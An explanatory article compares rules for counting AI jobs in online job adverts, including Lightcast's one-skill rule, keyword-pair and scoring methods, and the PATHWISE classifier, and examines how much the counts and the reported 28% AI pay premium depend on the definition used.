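### What adverts leave out, and what they exaggerate

The rule also misses a lot of AI work, as Lightcast acknowledges. Magrini points out that employers may not yet know what to ask for, may consider AI skills too common to mention, or may retrain their own staff without advertising. O'Kane adds that jobs developing AI are likely to appear online, while jobs that only use it are less likely to.

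Unadvertised use of generative AI seems to be very common. *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, cites a 2024 national survey in which nearly 27% of US workers had used generative AI at work. Lightcast found just over 80,000 US adverts with generative AI skills that year, about 0.2% of all adverts. The two figures should differ, because the survey covers everyone in work and the adverts cover only new openings, but the gap is so wide that adverts are a poor guide to how many people use the technology.

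Other adverts mention AI although the job hardly involves it. Magrini accepts that some employers use buzzwords "without clear meaning". CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and emerging technology, says adverts may also reflect a standard HR template or an employer's wish list. Some are for "ghost jobs", which employers do not intend to fill. Lightcast says its software uses context to separate skills from descriptions of the company, which should exclude some adverts from firms that merely call themselves "AI-driven". Lightcast does not say how often this works, and the software cannot help if an employer lists the buzzword as a requirement.

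Lightcast replies that adverts are timely and come directly from employers. Magrini calls them "one of the best signals we've got", and *Beyond The Buzz* accepts that they lag behind actual use but argues that they show the direction of change. This seems a fair defense of using adverts to follow trends, as long as employers' habits in writing them stay roughly the same, which is doubtful in years when AI suddenly becomes fashionable.

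Lightcast also draws the stronger conclusion that more than 80,000 workers must be using generative AI because more than 80,000 adverts listed it. There are surely more users than that, but the adverts aren't proof, because an employer may never fill the job or never give the new employee any AI work.

### Alternative rules

Economists have tried several ways to reduce these errors. Squicciarini and Nachtigall (2021), in *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, another OECD study, count an advert only if it contains at least two AI keywords from different groups. Their keywords include general terms, methods such as decision trees, applications such as computer vision, and software such as TensorFlow. They group closely related terms, such as "fuzzy c" and "fuzzy logic", so that an advert does not qualify by naming the same idea twice. They applied the rule to Burning Glass adverts from the United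 States, Britain, Canada and Singapore for 2012 to 2018, and found growth in all four countries. They aimed for a lower bound and accept that the rule misses some AI jobs, such as those whose adverts mention deep learning but no other AI skill.

Borgonovi and colleagues divide AI skills into generic and specific ones, and count a posting if it has at least one specific skill or at least two generic skills. But O'Kane, who worked on the study, describes the rule as requiring at least one specific skill. Across 14 countries, the AI share of postings rose by an average of 33% from 2019 to 2022, but did not exceed 1% in any country or year. The rule is a sensible precaution against hype, since a stray mention of "AI" is no longer enough for a posting to count. It does much less to exclude postings that mention servomotors, because that term is already very specific.

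Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, kept the one-skill rule but used a narrow list of skills such as machine learning, natural language processing and image recognition. They also tried a broader definition that included data science. They used US Burning Glass adverts from 2007 and 2010–2018. Because they wanted to study companies that use AI, they excluded the information sector and professional and business services, which mainly supply it. AI adverts grew quickly, especially after 2015, and grew most in workplaces with many tasks that AI could perform. Those workplaces also reduced their other hiring. They found no effect on total employment or wages at the occupation level, or on employment at the industry level.

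Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, give each skill a score instead of putting it on or off a list. The score depends on how often the skill appears alongside core AI skills such as machine learning and computer vision:

AI score of a skill = adverts with the skill and a core AI skill ÷ all adverts with the skill

An advert's score is the average of its skills' scores. Suppose 60% of adverts that mention ChatGPT also mention a core AI skill, so ChatGPT scores 0.6. If an advert for a curriculum writer also asks for editing, teaching and lesson planning, and each of these scores 0.01, the advert scores about 0.16. An advert for a machine-learning engineer would score much higher because most of its skills are related to AI.

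Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had faster growth in sales, employment and market value. This appears to conflict with the fall in hiring that Acemoglu and colleagues found. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest the results may differ because they looked at which workplaces had tasks suited to AI, while Babina and colleagues looked at which firms adopted it. The way each team identified AI adverts is probably not the main reason.

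### The PATHWISE classifier

PATHWISE is an online tool from Georgetown that maps AI and cybersecurity workers across the United States. It used to count whole occupations, but in 2026 it switched to a machine-learning classifier that identifies jobs developing AI in Lightcast adverts (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*).

For the classifier in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), experts labeled 1,023 adverts by hand, based on the job title and duties as well as the skills. The team then wrote more than 60 labeling rules, using either keywords or prompts to language models. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" is evidence of AI development, while the job title "attorney" is evidence against it. They used these rules to label 50,000 more adverts and trained the classifier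 on those.

The experts asked whether a job contributes directly to the technical development of AI and whether it requires technical AI skills. The written definition requires both, but the experts' decision table is slightly looser because it also includes jobs that contribute directly without requiring technical AI skills. For example, it includes a project manager on an AI development team but not a cloud database administrator.

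In a test on 108 adverts, the classifier was right 92% of the time. Rathinam and Kinoshita say in one place that 45 of these adverts were for AI development and in another that 63 were, but only 45 fits their accuracy figures. On that basis, the classifier found 43 of the 45 and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63.

Those 7 are 11% of the adverts it should have rejected. If it had wrongly flagged 11% of ordinary adverts too, it would have flagged more than 4 million in 2025 instead of 331,445. The test adverts must have been much harder to classify than average, probably because the team deliberately sampled some that mention AI or machine learning. The test therefore can't show how many of the 331,445 were flagged by mistake.

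### Five adverts under six rules

The table applies each rule to five invented adverts, with their AI-related terms in brackets. It assumes that Lightcast's software mistakes the phrase "AI-driven" for a skill. For the rule about generic and specific terms, the table uses the 2024 list and treats every named tool, method or device as specific.

| Advert | One skill on the 2024 list | Two keywords | One specific or two generic terms | Narrow list | Average score | PATHWISE |
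|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer (machine learning, deep learning, PyTorch) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |
| Curriculum writer (ChatGPT) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Fairly low | No |
| Data engineer (Apache Spark) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Medium | No |
| Technician (servomotors) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Very low | No |
| Salesperson ("AI-driven" firm) | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Fairly low | No |

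PATHWISE is the only one of the six designed to show who builds AI. The two-keyword rule, the narrow list and the average score come fairly close, because technical adverts usually mention several AI methods. Lightcast's rule is closest to showing who mentions AI or a listed related term. CSET objects to using such counts as the size of the "AI workforce" because they mix people who build AI with people who use it in other jobs.

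None of the six rules shows who uses AI. The curriculum writer is the table's clearest example of an AI user, but the two rules that include this advert also include the technician's.

Other researchers have tried to identify users separately. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), from the European think tanks interface and CEPS, keeps the one-skill rule but sorts AI skills into three levels, with prompt engineering at the lowest, basic machine learning in the middle and deep learning at the top. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) more directly counts adverts whose text indicates that the worker is expected to use AI tools. These were 2.3% of the adverts from the firms in its sample. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), the freelance platform Upwork has a language model judge the whole job post, including what the client seems to want.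 This could catch AI jobs whose posts contain no listed keyword, but it still gives all AI-related jobs a single label.

### How far apart are the counts?

All the figures below are for the United States and come from Lightcast or Burning Glass, so differences between figures for the same year are mostly due to the definition used.

| Year | Rule | AI postings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One keyword, including Python | 731,009 | 2.5% |
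| 2018 | Two keywords | 149,809 | 0.5% |
| 2022 | One listed skill (AI Index) | – | 2.0%, later revised to about 1.5% |
| 2022 | One specific or two generic terms | – | 0.84% |
| 2024 | One listed skill (AI Index) | about 658,000 | 1.79%, later revised to about 1.65% |
| 2024 | One of 349 skills (Atlanta Fed) | nearly 628,000 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | One listed skill (AI Index) | 994,372 | 2.56% |
| 2025 | PATHWISE classifier | 331,445 | 0.8% |

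The gap is largest for 2018, when requiring a second keyword removed four out of five adverts. Most of the removed adverts had Python as their only keyword. Lightcast's list excludes Python, so its one-skill rule would not have produced such a high count. Still, Squicciarini and Nachtigall found that requiring a third AI skill would have halved the remaining total.

The number of keywords required affects measured growth as well as the level. From 2012 to 2018, the AI share of US job adverts rose by about 70% under a one-keyword rule but nearly quadrupled under a two-keyword rule. One explanation is that employers who already wanted some AI skills began to ask for more of them. That would barely change the one-keyword share, because most of those adverts already qualified.

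For 2022, the AI Index share is about twice the 0.84% from Borgonovi and colleagues. The original AI Index figure of 2.0% is probably the fairer comparison, since both studies came out before Lightcast changed its tagging, but even the revised 1.5% is nearly 80% higher. The two teams may also have used somewhat different skill lists, so the need for a second generic term may not explain the whole gap.

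Galeano and colleagues built their own list by taking 294 skills from two Lightcast categories and adding 55 by hand, including Apache Spark. Their share for 2024 was surprisingly close to the AI Index's. An earlier Atlanta Fed study used only Lightcast's "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" category and found 1.62% for the first eight months of that year. The exact length of the list seems to matter less than the rule, presumably because a few common skills account for most of the adverts.

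In 2025, PATHWISE found a third as many AI postings as the AI Index. Defining AI jobs broadly, by occupation, gives a far higher number. For January 2010 to February 2026, Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 80 million AI postings with PATHWISE's old method, which included every advert in the chosen occupations, and 1.6 million with the new classifier. The classifier identifies only 52% of data scientist adverts as AI development.

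Comparisons with other sources of adverts are harder to interpret. The Indeed Hiring Lab studies adverts on Indeed's site, while the University of Maryland and the data company LinkUp use adverts from employers' websites for their AI Maps. If their AI shares differ from Lightcast's, the reason could be the definition, the mix of employers or the way each source handles duplicates. To find out, a researcher would have to apply the same rule to both sets of adverts.

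### Do AI skills raise pay by 28%?

The definition of an AI job also affects the measured pay gap. Lightcast reports that US adverts with at least one AI skill offer salaries 28% higher than adverts without any, a difference of about $18,000 a year. For adverts with at least two AI skills, the gap is 43%. Raising the minimum from one skill to two therefore widens the gap by 15 percentage points without any change in the salaries offered.

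The 28% doesn't support Lightcast's claim of an "immediate, quantifiable" return on training, because AI adverts differ from other adverts in many ways that affect pay. Nearly half of the AI adverts in 2024 were in information technology and computer science. Galeano and colleagues found AI skills in 4.7% of adverts that required a bachelor's degree, but only 0.5% of those that required a high school diploma. Lightcast does not describe any adjustment for occupation, education or experience.

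Suppose every IT job pays $110,000 and every other job pays $60,000, whether or not the advert mentions AI. If 49% of AI adverts and 5% of other adverts are for IT jobs, the average salary is $84,500 in AI adverts and $62,500 in the others. The AI average is 35% higher, even though AI skills add nothing to anyone's salary.

Lightcast also finds higher pay for AI adverts within fields other than IT, so the number of IT jobs can't explain the whole pay gap. But those fields include both junior and senior jobs, and some of the extra pay may be for seniority. In marketing and in science, adverts with one AI skill offer higher pay than adverts with two or more, and Lightcast suggests that the single skill often appears in adverts for senior roles. A better test would compare adverts from the same employer for the same job, at the same level and in the same place, where only some list AI skills.
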